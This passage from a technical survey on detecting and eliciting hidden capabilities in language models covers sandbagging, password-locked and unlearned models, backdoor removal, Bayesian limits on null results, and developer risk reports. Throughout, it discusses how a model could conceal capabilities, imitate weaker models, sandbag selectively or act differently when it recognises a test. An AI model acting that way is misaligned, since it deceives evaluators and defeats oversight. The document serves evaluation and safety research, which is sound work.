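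The result also depends on how well the researcher optimises the prompt. In a larger Pythia model, a prompt of 64 vectors gave a worse pathfinding loss than one of 16 (0.588 against 0.544). A longer prompt should be able to do about as well as a shorter one, so the training had probably not found the best 64 vectors. Nordby had limited computing power and stopped most runs before they had converged.

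A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids the worry that training has written a new skill into them, but a long one can still carry a lot of information. Even a single vector in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 adjustable numbers, 630 times as many as the 13 in the maths experiment, so a "one-vector" result is not necessarily a smaller change than a "13-parameter" one.

### Training with random rewards

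Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ask how far a model can improve when nothing in its rewards indicates which answers are correct. They call the score a model can attain through further training its reachability. For a model with weights $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$,

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\mathbb E\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\big],$$

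where $J$ is the score, $\mathfrak A$ is the set of allowed training procedures, and the average is over the randomness in training. The smallest budget that reaches a target score is then a measure of effort.

The tested procedure is reinforcement learning in which a coin flip decides each reward. If the model writes four answers to a question and the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, training makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely, regardless of which answers are correct.

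If rewards are assigned by coin flip and the model scores higher against the real answer key after training, the rewards can't have taught it which answers were right. Suppose two training runs have the same coin flips and other random choices but different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so the model writes the same answers, receives the same rewards and ends up with the same weights in both.

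Random rewards push the model in opposite directions equally often, so the average push is zero. A particular run can still drift toward better performance, depending on the model and the prompts. Mao and colleagues tested saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on newly generated maths problems. The table shows the average gain after 500 steps.

| Stage of OLMo-2's original training | Starting score | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
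|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training, on more task-focused data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

The eight runs behind the last average varied widely. Four reached 59% to 77.5%, and those four produced the gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

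Differences between models explain part of this. The researchers trained two versions of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the version from mid-training gained more than the version from the end of pretraining. The gains were 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 versus 2.9 with another.

The prompts can still provide information. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Some runs still improved greatly, the best from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the researchers also removed the instruction, scores never rose above 23%. A gain doesn't prove that the model had the complete capability beforehand, because the model may have developed part of it by practising on its own answers.

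Reporting only the best run also reintroduces information from the answer key. Choosing one of $N$ runs by its score can add up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information about the key, or 3 bits for eight runs. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

Mao and colleagues studied ordinary models, not models that deliberately underperform. A model that is underperforming might not respond to random rewards at all, because they favour its deliberate mistakes as often as its correct answers. A large gain would suggest that the model was already close to having the capability, but no gain would be little evidence either way.

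### Equal scores do not mean equal effort

An evaluator might hope to skip all this and estimate the effort from a model's current scores. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, prove that this can't work whenever two models with the same scores respond differently to the same training. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the average changes that the training causes in the two models' scores, per unit of training. A predictor that sees only the current scores must make the same prediction for both models, and its errors $e$ and $e'$ satisfy

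$$\max\{e,e'\}\ge\tfrac12\lVert r-r'\rVert.$$

The best it can do is predict the midpoint, which is wrong by half the difference for each model.

Two versions of OLMo-2 are a real example. Both scored 3.5% on the maths problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A prediction based only on the starting score would have been the same for both, so it would have been wrong by at least 23 points for one of them.

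Liu and colleagues propose giving four copies of a model different brief trainings and measuring how five capabilities change in each. They use these 20 changes to predict how the model will respond to other brief trainings. On GLM-4-9B, a model held out for testing, two versions of the method reduced the average squared error by 72% and 78% compared with predictions from current scores. On science, however, one version predicted the wrong direction of change for all 27 saved states of the model. The method predicts the effect of a brief training, but not how much training a model would need to reach a particular score.

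### What the measures leave out

None of the measures includes everything that a person would have to spend to bring out a capability.

| Measure | What it counts as effort | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Numbers that training can change | Examples, graded answers and computing |
| Excess description length | Information gained from the training answers | The cost of getting the answers, and repeated passes over them |
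| Soft-prompt length | Vectors added to the input | The size of each vector, training data and computing |
| Reachability under random rewards | Training budget needed for a given score | Choosing the prompts, and failed runs |

They also leave out skill, such as knowing which layer to change or which learning rate to try. For a dangerous capability, finding the right data can take the most effort, since someone who wants help with a weapon may have no correct answers to train on.

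For any of these measures, the least effort is a minimum over all possible methods:

$$E^*(M,T)=\min\{\text{cost}(a): \text{method } a \text{ brings model } M \text{ to score } T\}.$$

If a method succeeds with effort $c$, then $E^*\le c$. To prove that $E^*$ is greater than $c$, an evaluator would have to rule out every method that takes effort $c$ or less, including those that nobody has invented. A new method can greatly lower the measured effort without any change to the model being tested. For example, LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with few parameters, has to train about 3 million of them in Llama3-8B even at its smallest setting, while the method that Morris and colleagues introduced can train as few as one.

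A smaller change can have the same effect. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (Chapman, 2024) found that a model's score after fine-tuning with one prompt format was not a useful upper bound on its score when the same information was arranged differently. Many people trying different formats could therefore find an easier method that a single evaluator had missed.

An evaluator may still be able to judge whether a particular group could do the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a testing team with 100 full-time contractors, who may be more numerous and more skilled than the lone attackers they stand in for. Both groups can read newly published methods, so the team would have to repeat its tests as better methods appear.

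## Does a limit on detection limit the effort of elicitation?

A limit on detection usually doesn't limit the effort elicitation takes. The data processing inequality restricts what an evaluator can learn from activations a model has already produced, while elicitation makes the model produce new ones. A capability can be easy to elicit even if it leaves no trace in the recorded activations, and practically impossible to elicit even if it is easy to detect. The inequality does restrict the effort in a few situations, such as when an evaluator has to guess a password using only the activations.

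### Why elicitation is not post-processing

The inequality applies to a chain:

$$\theta\;\to\;X\;\to\;Y.$$

Here $\theta$ is the kind of model (concealing or incapable), $X$ is the recorded activations and $Y$ is the output of a readout. The readout gets information about the model only through $X$, so anything $Y$ reveals about $\theta$ must already be in $X$.

Elicitation goes back to the model. Let $u$ be an intervention, such as adding a sentence to the prompt or training the model on one example. The evaluator applies $u$, runs the model again and gets a new recording, $X_u$:

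$$\theta\;\to\;X_u\;\to\;Y_u.$$

The new recording comes from the model, not from the old recording, so it can contain information that $X$ lacked. The inequality still applies to readouts of $X_u$, but their limit is $\mathrm{TV}(P_u,Q_u)$, where $P_u$ and $Q_u$ are the new populations of concealing and incapable models. This limit may be much larger than $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

For example, suppose the TV between the original recordings is 0.05, so even the best readout is wrong 47.5% of the time when concealing and incapable models are equally common. After one intervention, concealing models solve a test problem 80% of the time and incapable models 10% of the time. The probability of solving the problem differs by 0.7 between the populations, so the new TV is at least 0.7 and the lowest possible error is at most 15%.

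Elicitation is also a kind of processing, because the new activations are computed from the model's weights. So if the evaluator chooses $u$ without knowing which kind of model it is, $\mathrm{TV}(P_u,Q_u)$ cannot exceed the TV between the two populations of weights. But this second limit rarely constrains elicitation. If the weights determine whether a model has the capability, the TV between the two populations of weights is 1, and the inequality does not rule out an intervention that separates the two kinds perfectly.

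Chen calls the general principle a post-processing boundary. If every observation an evaluator can make has the same distribution in two situations, no later computation can tell them apart, and the evaluator needs a different experiment. In Chen's constructed example, each situation has a visible 10-bit label and one hidden bit, which a program can read only at the right one of 1,024 addresses. A program that ran 4,096 steps of computation on the public information was wrong half the time. A program that could try one address had a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one. Another program first received 16 labels with their correct addresses and inferred the rule connecting them. It then found the right address for every new label on the first try, and its error fell to zero.

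The total variation distance was 0 for the public information and 1 for the right address throughout. Only the difficulty of finding that address changed, so these distances alone cannot determine the effort of elicitation. The example is unusually easy, since it has no noise and the program was given the form of the rule in advance. The program also needed an exhaustive search to collect the 16 addresses, but only once.

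### How much a new recording can add

When an evaluator can choose between interventions, the most informative one sets the limit on detection. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, study a tester who picks an experiment before each reading. With two possibilities to tell apart, the error after $n$ independent readings shrinks roughly like $e^{-nC_u}$, where

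$$C_u=-\min_{0\le s\le1}\ln\int p_u(x)^s\,q_u(x)^{1-s}\,dx$$

is the Chernoff information of experiment $u$. They prove that the best achievable rate is the largest $C_u$ on offer, and that the tester can reach it by repeating a single experiment.

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means $d$ apart, $C_u$ is $d^2/8$. With the means 0.5 apart, as in the earlier example, an evaluator needs 87 independent readings to reduce the error to 1%. If a different prompt moves the means to 2 apart, 6 readings are enough.

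When there are three or more possibilities, choosing each experiment based on earlier results can work better than any plan fixed in advance. Evaluators are usually in this position, because a low score may come from sandbagging, a bad prompt or real inability. But the theorem assumes that the tester knows how each kind of model responds to each experiment, and evaluators of language models rarely know this.

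An intervention can also fail to distinguish tests where a model is sandbagging from tests where it performs well. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models. The best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the original score (spread 0.12) on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times (spread 0.08) on tests where they performed well, so the two sets of results overlapped heavily. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests reduced refusals to almost zero but lowered most of their other scores.

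Successful training can make the two kinds of model more alike. If both learn to win at tic-tac-toe by copying the same moves, the evaluator can no longer tell from their new scores which one had the hidden capability. The evaluator should therefore keep the original recordings. The TV for the pair $(X,X_u)$ is at least as large as the TV for either recording alone, because discarding a recording is a form of processing, and processing cannot increase TV.

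### Capabilities that are hard to detect but easy to bring out

The hand-built network described earlier, whose extra component outputs zero unless a rare token appears, is an extreme case. Suppose this component contains the hidden capability, and the incapable model is the same network without the component. The TV is 0 on prompts that lack the token, but anyone who knows the token can elicit the capability by typing it. Someone who doesn't know the token can find it in at most 100,000 runs by trying each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary.

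Oak is a less extreme case. The probes missed its sandbagging, but training on one correct demonstration was enough to bring out its hacking skill. This shows that an evaluator can bring out a capability without a working detector. It doesn't show that the TV was small, because other readouts might have worked on Oak.

Taylor and colleagues point out that elicitation, unlike detection, doesn't have to avoid false alarms. If training also improves a harmless model, it can't reliably detect sandbagging, but it works just as well for elicitation. For now, they recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

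Removal without detection also has a mathematical counterpart. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They give the example of a program that adds numbers on a clock face with $n$ hours, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add $x$ and $y$ more reliably, we can pick a random number $r$ and compute

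$$(x+r)+(y-r),$$

using the faulty program for all three steps. The $r$ cancels out, and all three steps are right about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with new random numbers and take the majority answer, it is wrong only about 1% of the time. We never have to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea to remove backdoors from some machine-learning models, including ones that no efficient analyst can detect. The proofs require the correct answers to have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. Nobody knows of such a structure for hacking puzzles, and removing a backdoor is a different task from bringing out a skill. Still, the result shows that a hidden behaviour isn't necessarily hard to remove just because it is undetectable.

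In their strongest definition of success, the repaired model has nearly the same distribution whether or not the original had a backdoor. The TV after the repair is close to 0, so a successful repair also removes the evidence that anything was wrong. This is one reason to keep working on detection. Taylor and colleagues want detection to learn whether models are sandbagging and to check whether elicitation has worked.

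### Capabilities that are easy to detect but hard to bring out

A defender may also be able to detect a backdoor without being able to trigger it. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the model, although they are not completely undetectable.

If a developer locked a capability this way, an evaluator might detect the lock, with a TV close to 1, but still be unable to find out what the model could do. A better detector would not help, because the effort needed to find the key would depend on the difficulty of a cryptographic problem, and the data processing inequality doesn't measure that difficulty.

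### Unlearned models whose knowledge comes back

Unlearned models illustrate the difference between detection and elicitation. Dingeto's readout detected almost no sign of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning with RMU, although it scored 0.75 on a positive control, so the readout was working. Yet Dingeto cites four studies in which light fine-tuning, retraining on harmless material or small edits to the weights recovered much of what unlearning had seemed to remove.

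Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject might simply teach it again. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) avoids this by fine-tuning on unrelated material. The researchers erased a concept from networks that had learned sets of logical clauses, then fine-tuned the networks on other clauses that didn't contain the concept. The concept could still return. Nearly all of the change in the weights during fine-tuning ran along the same line as the erasure, so fine-tuning had mostly undone it.

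Sometimes a new prompt is enough to recover a hidden capability, and it can also make the capability easier to detect in activations. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, the original Zephyr-7B model answered 66.5% of a set of biology questions correctly. After unlearning with a method called ELM, it scored about 30%, where guessing would score 25%. Adding Hindi filler text before each question raised the score to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of the lost performance. With the filler text, linear probes also became much better at finding the right answers in the model's activations.

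The weights and the questions were the same in both conditions, so the filler text must have caused the model to compute something different. These probes were used to find right answers, not to tell concealing models from incapable ones, but the principle is the same: a new prompt gave the readout more informative activations. The researchers don't know why Hindi filler works. Other rewordings, such as turning the question into a poem or a conversation, were less effective.

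The filler did not help with RMU, and probes found no meaningful information in the RMU model's activations.

### Guessing a password from activations

Recorded activations can reduce the effort of elicitation by showing an evaluator where to intervene. For example, Le and colleagues used them to choose a direction for steering. Steering in that direction unlocked models as well as fine-tuning did, without changing the weights. If an evaluator has no other guide, the amount of information in the activations limits how much effort the evaluator can save. The bounds in this and the next two parts are elementary arguments from probability theory, not published results about language models.

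Suppose a model's capability appears only with a password drawn at random from $2^k$ possibilities. The evaluator first records some activations, then starts guessing, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Without the activations, the first guess is right with probability $2^{-k}$. Let $L$ be the number of times the activations double this probability, averaged over all possible recordings. The best first guess is then right with probability

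$$2^{L-k}.$$

This $L$ is the leak in bits, measured by what is called min-entropy. The best strategy with $N$ guesses is to try the $N$ likeliest passwords. None of them is likelier than the first, so

$$\Pr(\text{success in } N \text{ guesses})\le N\cdot 2^{L-k}.$$

A readout can't increase $L$, because guessing from its output is one way of guessing from the activations. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove a more general result in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Under their definition, a leak of $L$ bits multiplies the chance of guessing any discrete fact about the secret by at most $2^L$, even with several guesses. This kind of leak also satisfies the data processing inequality.

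The table shows the minimum number of guesses needed for an even chance of finding a 40-bit password. The times assume the evaluator can test 1,000 passwords a second.

| Leak from the activations | Minimum guesses for an even chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 550 billion | 17 years |
| 10 bits | 540 million | 6 days |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 9 minutes |
| 30 bits | 512 | Half a second |

For comparison, Issa and colleagues mention an attack on a real system in which the attacker used keystroke timing to narrow the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, a leak of about 8 bits.

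Mutual information would be the wrong measure to use for $L$, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. One recording reveals the whole of a 40-bit password one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first six bits. The first has slightly less mutual information with the password, about 5.2 bits compared with 6, but it gives a 1 in 8 chance of getting the password right at the first attempt, compared with about 1 in 17 billion for the second. In the min-entropy sense, the first leaks about 37 bits and the second leaks 6.

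The bound can also greatly understate the effort. For the recording with a 37-bit leak, the formula allows an even chance of success after four guesses. But the evaluator either sees the password immediately or learns almost nothing about it, and reaching an even chance overall would take about 410 billion guesses.

The bound also depends on the assumption that wrong guesses reveal nothing about the password. Suppose the 40-bit password has five characters with 256 possibilities each, and the model's behaviour changes slightly with each additional correct character. The evaluator can then find the characters one at a time, in at most 1,280 guesses. Greenblatt and colleagues found that their locked models responded to prompts very close to the real password, so a real search might be easier than the bound implies.

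Fine-tuning doesn't require searching for the password, so the method doesn't depend on whether the password has 40 bits or 400. But it could fail on some hand-built locks. If the locked component outputs exactly zero on every training example, and would still do so after any small change to its weights, gradient descent provides no signal about how to open it.

This limit depends on how much the activations reveal about the password, not on the total variation distance (TV) between concealing and incapable models. The activations could make it obvious that a model has a password lock, with a TV of 1, and still reveal nothing about the password.

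### When every intervention leaves the models nearly alike

A limit on detection becomes a limit on elicitation if it covers every intervention the evaluator could try. Suppose the evaluator tries $m$ interventions and counts them as successful if the model's score passes a chosen threshold. Success is an event in the complete record of all the attempts. If $\mathrm{TV}_m$ is the distance between the two populations of complete records, then

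$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{concealing})\le\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{incapable})+\mathrm{TV}_m.$$

When $\mathrm{TV}_m$ is small, the interventions can succeed at most slightly more often on concealing models than on incapable ones. They could still succeed on both if they teach the skill.

To bound $\mathrm{TV}_m$, imagine running a concealing model and an incapable model side by side, with their random choices matched so that the results agree as often as possible. Suppose each intervention has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being the first to produce a difference. The probability that any of the $m$ interventions does so is then at most $m\varepsilon$, which gives

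$$\mathrm{TV}_m\le m\varepsilon.$$

An evaluator's advantage is the share of concealing models they flag minus the share of incapable models they flag, and it can't exceed $\mathrm{TV}_m$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, an evaluator therefore needs at least 900 interventions to reach an advantage of 0.9.

Sometimes 900 attempts are enough. Suppose an evaluator has a list of 1,000 candidate passwords, exactly one of which works on any concealing model. Trying 900 different passwords finds it with probability 0.9, because each failure shortens the list. If failures don't narrow the search and the attempts are independent, Srivastava's bound of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$ applies, and the minimum rises to 2,302. The number can be much larger if each attempt produces only a faint statistical difference. Telling apart two bell curves whose total variation distance is 0.001 with an advantage of 0.9 takes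 about 1.7 million independent readings.

The evaluator has to know that each intervention's result adds little given all the earlier results, not just that it looks uninformative by itself. In the earlier example of two numbers with matching or opposite signs, each number alone has a TV of 0, but the two together have a TV of 1.

That is hard to establish, because the bound must cover every prompt, change to the activations and kind of training that the evaluator has the resources to try. A single intervention that separates the two kinds of model disproves it. The bound is more useful for concealment that survives elicitation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that changing the evaluator can help with a model that conceals its capabilities this way, but that more elicitation doesn't.

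### When a readout decides which models to elicit

Elicitation can take a lot of work, so an evaluator might use a readout to choose which models to try it on. When the readout is wrong, the evaluator either wastes effort on a model that lacks the capability or skips elicitation on one that is hiding it.

Suppose there are $n$ models, a fraction $\pi$ of them are concealing, and the evaluator wants to flag a share $y$ of those. A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV, so it must also flag at least $y-\mathrm{TV}$ of the incapable models. The average number of incapable models that go through elicitation is therefore at least

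$$(y-\mathrm{TV})(1-\pi)\,n.$$

In the phase of the auditing game that allowed training, the blue team had 80 person-hours to study five models, or 16 person-hours per model. The table applies this rate to 1,000 models, 50 of which are concealing capabilities, and assumes the evaluator wants to catch 95% of those 50.

| TV between the recordings | Incapable models elicited, at least | Person-hours spent on them |
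|---|---|---|
| 0 | 903 | 14,440 |
| 0.2 | 713 | 11,400 |
| 0.5 | 428 | 6,840 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 760 |

These are minimums, and most detectors would do worse. For the earlier bell curves, which have a TV of about 0.2, catching 95% of the concealing models means flagging about 830 incapable ones.

Some of the work on incapable models may still be useful, because it can show that a low score came partly from a poor prompt or a formatting error. The evaluator can also ignore the readout and elicit all 1,000 models, which makes sense when elicitation takes little effort, such as one demonstration and an automated training run. The detection limit affects how well the evaluator can target the effort, but it doesn't change how much effort each model needs.

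### Where the limit applies

| Situation | Does the data processing inequality limit the evaluator? |
|---|---|
| Analysing activations already recorded | Yes. No readout can exceed the TV between the two populations. |
| Running the model with a new prompt or a known password | No. The new recording has its own TV, which may be higher. |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | No. The method needs neither a detector nor a password. |
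| Retraining an unlearned model after a readout finds nothing | No. The knowledge may return even though the readout missed it. |
| Opening a visible lock with an unknown key | Not through TV. The difficulty of finding the key sets the effort. |
| Guessing a $k$-bit password with only activations as a guide | Yes. $N$ guesses succeed with probability at most $N\cdot2^{L-k}$. |
| Trying interventions that all leave the models nearly alike | Yes. An advantage of $a$ takes at least $a/\varepsilon$ interventions. |
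| Using a readout to choose which models to elicit | Yes for the total effort wasted, but not for the effort each model needs. |

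## What may an evaluator conclude when nothing is found?

If the readouts show no sign of a hidden capability, and neither new prompts nor fine-tuning raises the model's score, an evaluator may conclude that a hidden capability is less likely than before. How much less likely depends on how often the same tests detect hidden capabilities in models that have them. To conclude that the capability is absent, the evaluator would have to assume that the tests could not have missed it.

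### What an observer cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* describes any observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, by the inputs it cannot tell apart. If $P_A(s)$ is what observer $A$ perceives when shown input $s$, then two inputs $s$ and $s'$ belong to the same cell when

$$P_A(s)=P_A(s').$$

The cells form the observer's partition. An observer sees only which cell an input falls in, so it must give the same verdict for every input in a cell. One observer is at least as sharp as another if each of its cells lies inside one of the other's cells.

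In the paper's worked example, a judge assesses maths solutions. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it groups the solutions into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. The judge sends a model a solution, and the model passes if it returns one with the same final answer.

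| Model | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | Reasoning and final answer | Passes every time |
| Answer reader | Final answer only | Passes every time |
| Misreader | Final answer only, and mistakes an 8 for a 3 | Fails on a 3 or an 8 |

The full reader can pass by always returning a valid solution with the right final answer, as the answer reader does, so the judge can't tell which of them understands reasoning. The misreader gives the same reply to a 3 and an 8, and that reply can't match both. A model can therefore hide that it sees more than its judge, but it can't hide that it sees less.

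If the judge treated failure as a sign of concealment, it would accuse the misreader and clear a full reader that was hiding its ability. The team in the auditing game similarly mistook ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning lets the pair tell all 20 solutions apart, so a cooperative full reader can now prove that it reads the reasoning. But a full reader that keeps returning valid solutions fails on every flawed one, exactly as the answer reader does, so the judges still can't tell whether a reader is hiding the ability or lacks it.

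If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations for those inputs must differ. If the outputs are the same, the activations may still differ in a way that the probe discards. Suppose a model represents a valid solution with the answer 8 as (8, 1) and a flawed solution with the same answer as (8, 0). A probe that reads only the first number outputs 8 both times. A null result proves that the model draws no distinction only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations, and a probe that answers "honest" or "dishonest" discards nearly all of it.

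Finding that a model distinguishes two questions doesn't prove much either. If the questions have different answers, the model must tell them apart to answer both correctly, but it may tell them apart and still be unable to answer them. Copying also counts as perception under the theory, so a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word has the finest possible partition, whatever it understands. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a null result can't prove that a capability is absent than at estimating what a particular model can do.

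### Whether eliciting harder can help

*What Lies Beyond Perception* also argues that only a sharper evaluator, not further elicitation, can raise the level of ability a test certifies. The proof covers exact imitation. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle give the weaker model's answer to every input, and an evaluator who reads only answers could not then tell the two apart.

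Matching a weaker model on every input is a demanding condition. Cedar, the model that imitated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did not meet it, because its answers improved when it received a password. A model that did meet it would never use its extra ability unless its weights changed, so its answers could do no more harm than the weaker model's. The greater worry is a model that matches the weaker one on every prompt the evaluator tries but does better after release, though a new prompt can expose such a model.

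The proof also shows only that a suitable set of answers exists, not that the model can produce those answers. To imitate a weaker model, the model has to predict the weaker model's mistakes.

The proof does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The theory treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, which may no longer imitate anything. The paper acknowledges this, and also that adding noise to the weights can expose concealment for the same reason. Its prediction that more elicitation will not improve detection applies only when the elicitation leaves the imitation intact.

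If a model's imitation of a weaker model stays equally convincing however hard the evaluator elicits, the prediction that harder elicitation won't help is nearly true by definition. In practice, it matters how often the imitation continues under elicitation. In most experiments on password-locked models, fine-tuning on a few good answers stopped it.

### Two claims that elicitation can support

An evaluator whose elicitation finds nothing may want to make one of two claims, which need different assumptions. The first is that nobody with certain skills and resources could get a dangerous performance out of the model. The second is that the model will not do better on its own after release than it did in the test.

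The claim about people holds only if the testers are at least as capable as those they stand in for, like the team of 100 contractors described earlier. The situation must also stay roughly fixed, or the developer must be able to respond when it changes. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve, and add safeguards if the results get worse. Once the weights are published, the developer can't take them back, and no testing team can match everyone who might work on the model in future.

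The claim about the model is harder to support, because the model may be sandbagging. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes it on one set of tasks and measures it on another. A low score after training limits what the model will do only under three assumptions:

- If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- The training penalises holding back.
- The training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

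The first assumption can fail by chance. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set, so the model is never trained on it.

The second fails when graders can't recognise a better answer, or when the people who write the demonstrations are less skilled than the model. Training an AI agent on even expert demonstrations could lower its performance, because the agent may do best with a strategy that no human would use, such as trying hundreds of variations and checking the score each time.

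The third assumption can fail if the sandbagging is rare. A model that holds back on one training task in 1,000 loses little reward, so training may not remove the sandbagging. The assumption can also fail if the model recognises when it is being trained and performs well only then, as in the experiment by Ryd and colleagues.

Selective sandbagging risks detection, though, because a model that fails one task but does well on similar ones looks suspicious. If it holds back on many tasks instead, ordinary training has more chances to remove the behaviour. An evaluator can use this argument only when they know roughly how well an honest model should do. It doesn't help much with unusual skills, such as fooling a probe.

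### How much a null result should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model is concealing a capability, and assume that it otherwise lacks it. Let $d$ be the test's detection rate, which is the probability that it finds the capability in a concealing model, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm on an incapable one. After a null result,

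$$\frac{\Pr(\text{concealing}\mid\text{null})}{\Pr(\text{incapable}\mid\text{null})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

The table shows the probability that the model is concealing something despite a null result, for a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detection rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
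| 80% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a test detects only one in five of the models that conceal a capability, finding nothing hardly changes the evaluator's belief. Even if the test detects 95% of them, an evaluator who began by thinking concealment as likely as not is left with about a 1 in 20 chance that the model is concealing something.

For a readout, the data processing inequality limits how reassuring a null result can be. Since $d-f$ can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), a null result multiplies the odds of concealment by at least

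$$1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{1-f}.$$

If the total variation distance is 0.2 and the false alarm rate is 5%, a null result multiplies the odds of a hidden capability by at least 0.79. An evaluator who started with a 10% probability can't go below about 8% based on that readout, however good it is. A null result from fine-tuning has a different limit, which may be much lower.

Estimates of the detection rate $d$ come from model organisms. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. If these were 17 independent trials, the true detection rate could still be as low as 84%, because a method with that rate would succeed 17 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, and with a false alarm rate of 5%, a null result would lower the probability that a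 model is hiding a capability from 10% to about 1.9%.

But the 17 trials were not independent, since several used the same model, and all of the models were following an instruction. Noise recovered almost nothing on the eleven password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a concealing model resembles the instructed kind, for which the test works 95% of the time, and that the test never works on any other kind. The test would then detect 47.5% of concealing models, and a null result would lower the evaluator's suspicion only from 10% to 5.8%. Even if the test caught every model of the instructed kind, the suspicion would still be 5.5%. Testing more models of that kind would not help, so the evaluator would need model organisms that hold back in other ways, or a test that works on them.

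### What developers and institutes conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. A hidden capability could be any skill, but a model would need some covert capability to sandbag convincingly.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence for the claim is that models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. This evidence is itself a null result from tests, and a model that was good at all four might fail the tests on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert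 capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might sandbag, either because a person instructs it to underperform or because it chooses to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal use. It also plans to keep some arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

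Critics doubt that the tests are sensitive enough. Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the assessment of its alignment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment a lot, especially if the model is dangerously misaligned. If he is right, the detection rate would be lowest for dangerously misaligned models, so an average over ordinary model organisms would be too optimistic.

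METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and concluded that other such behaviour might remain undetected. These misses are valuable evidence about the detection rate because nobody planted the behaviour. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on that report, so it checked the argument but did not independently test the models.

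Readouts suggest models often act on the belief that they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audits. In 43% of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, an outsider can't tell how much to discount a good result.

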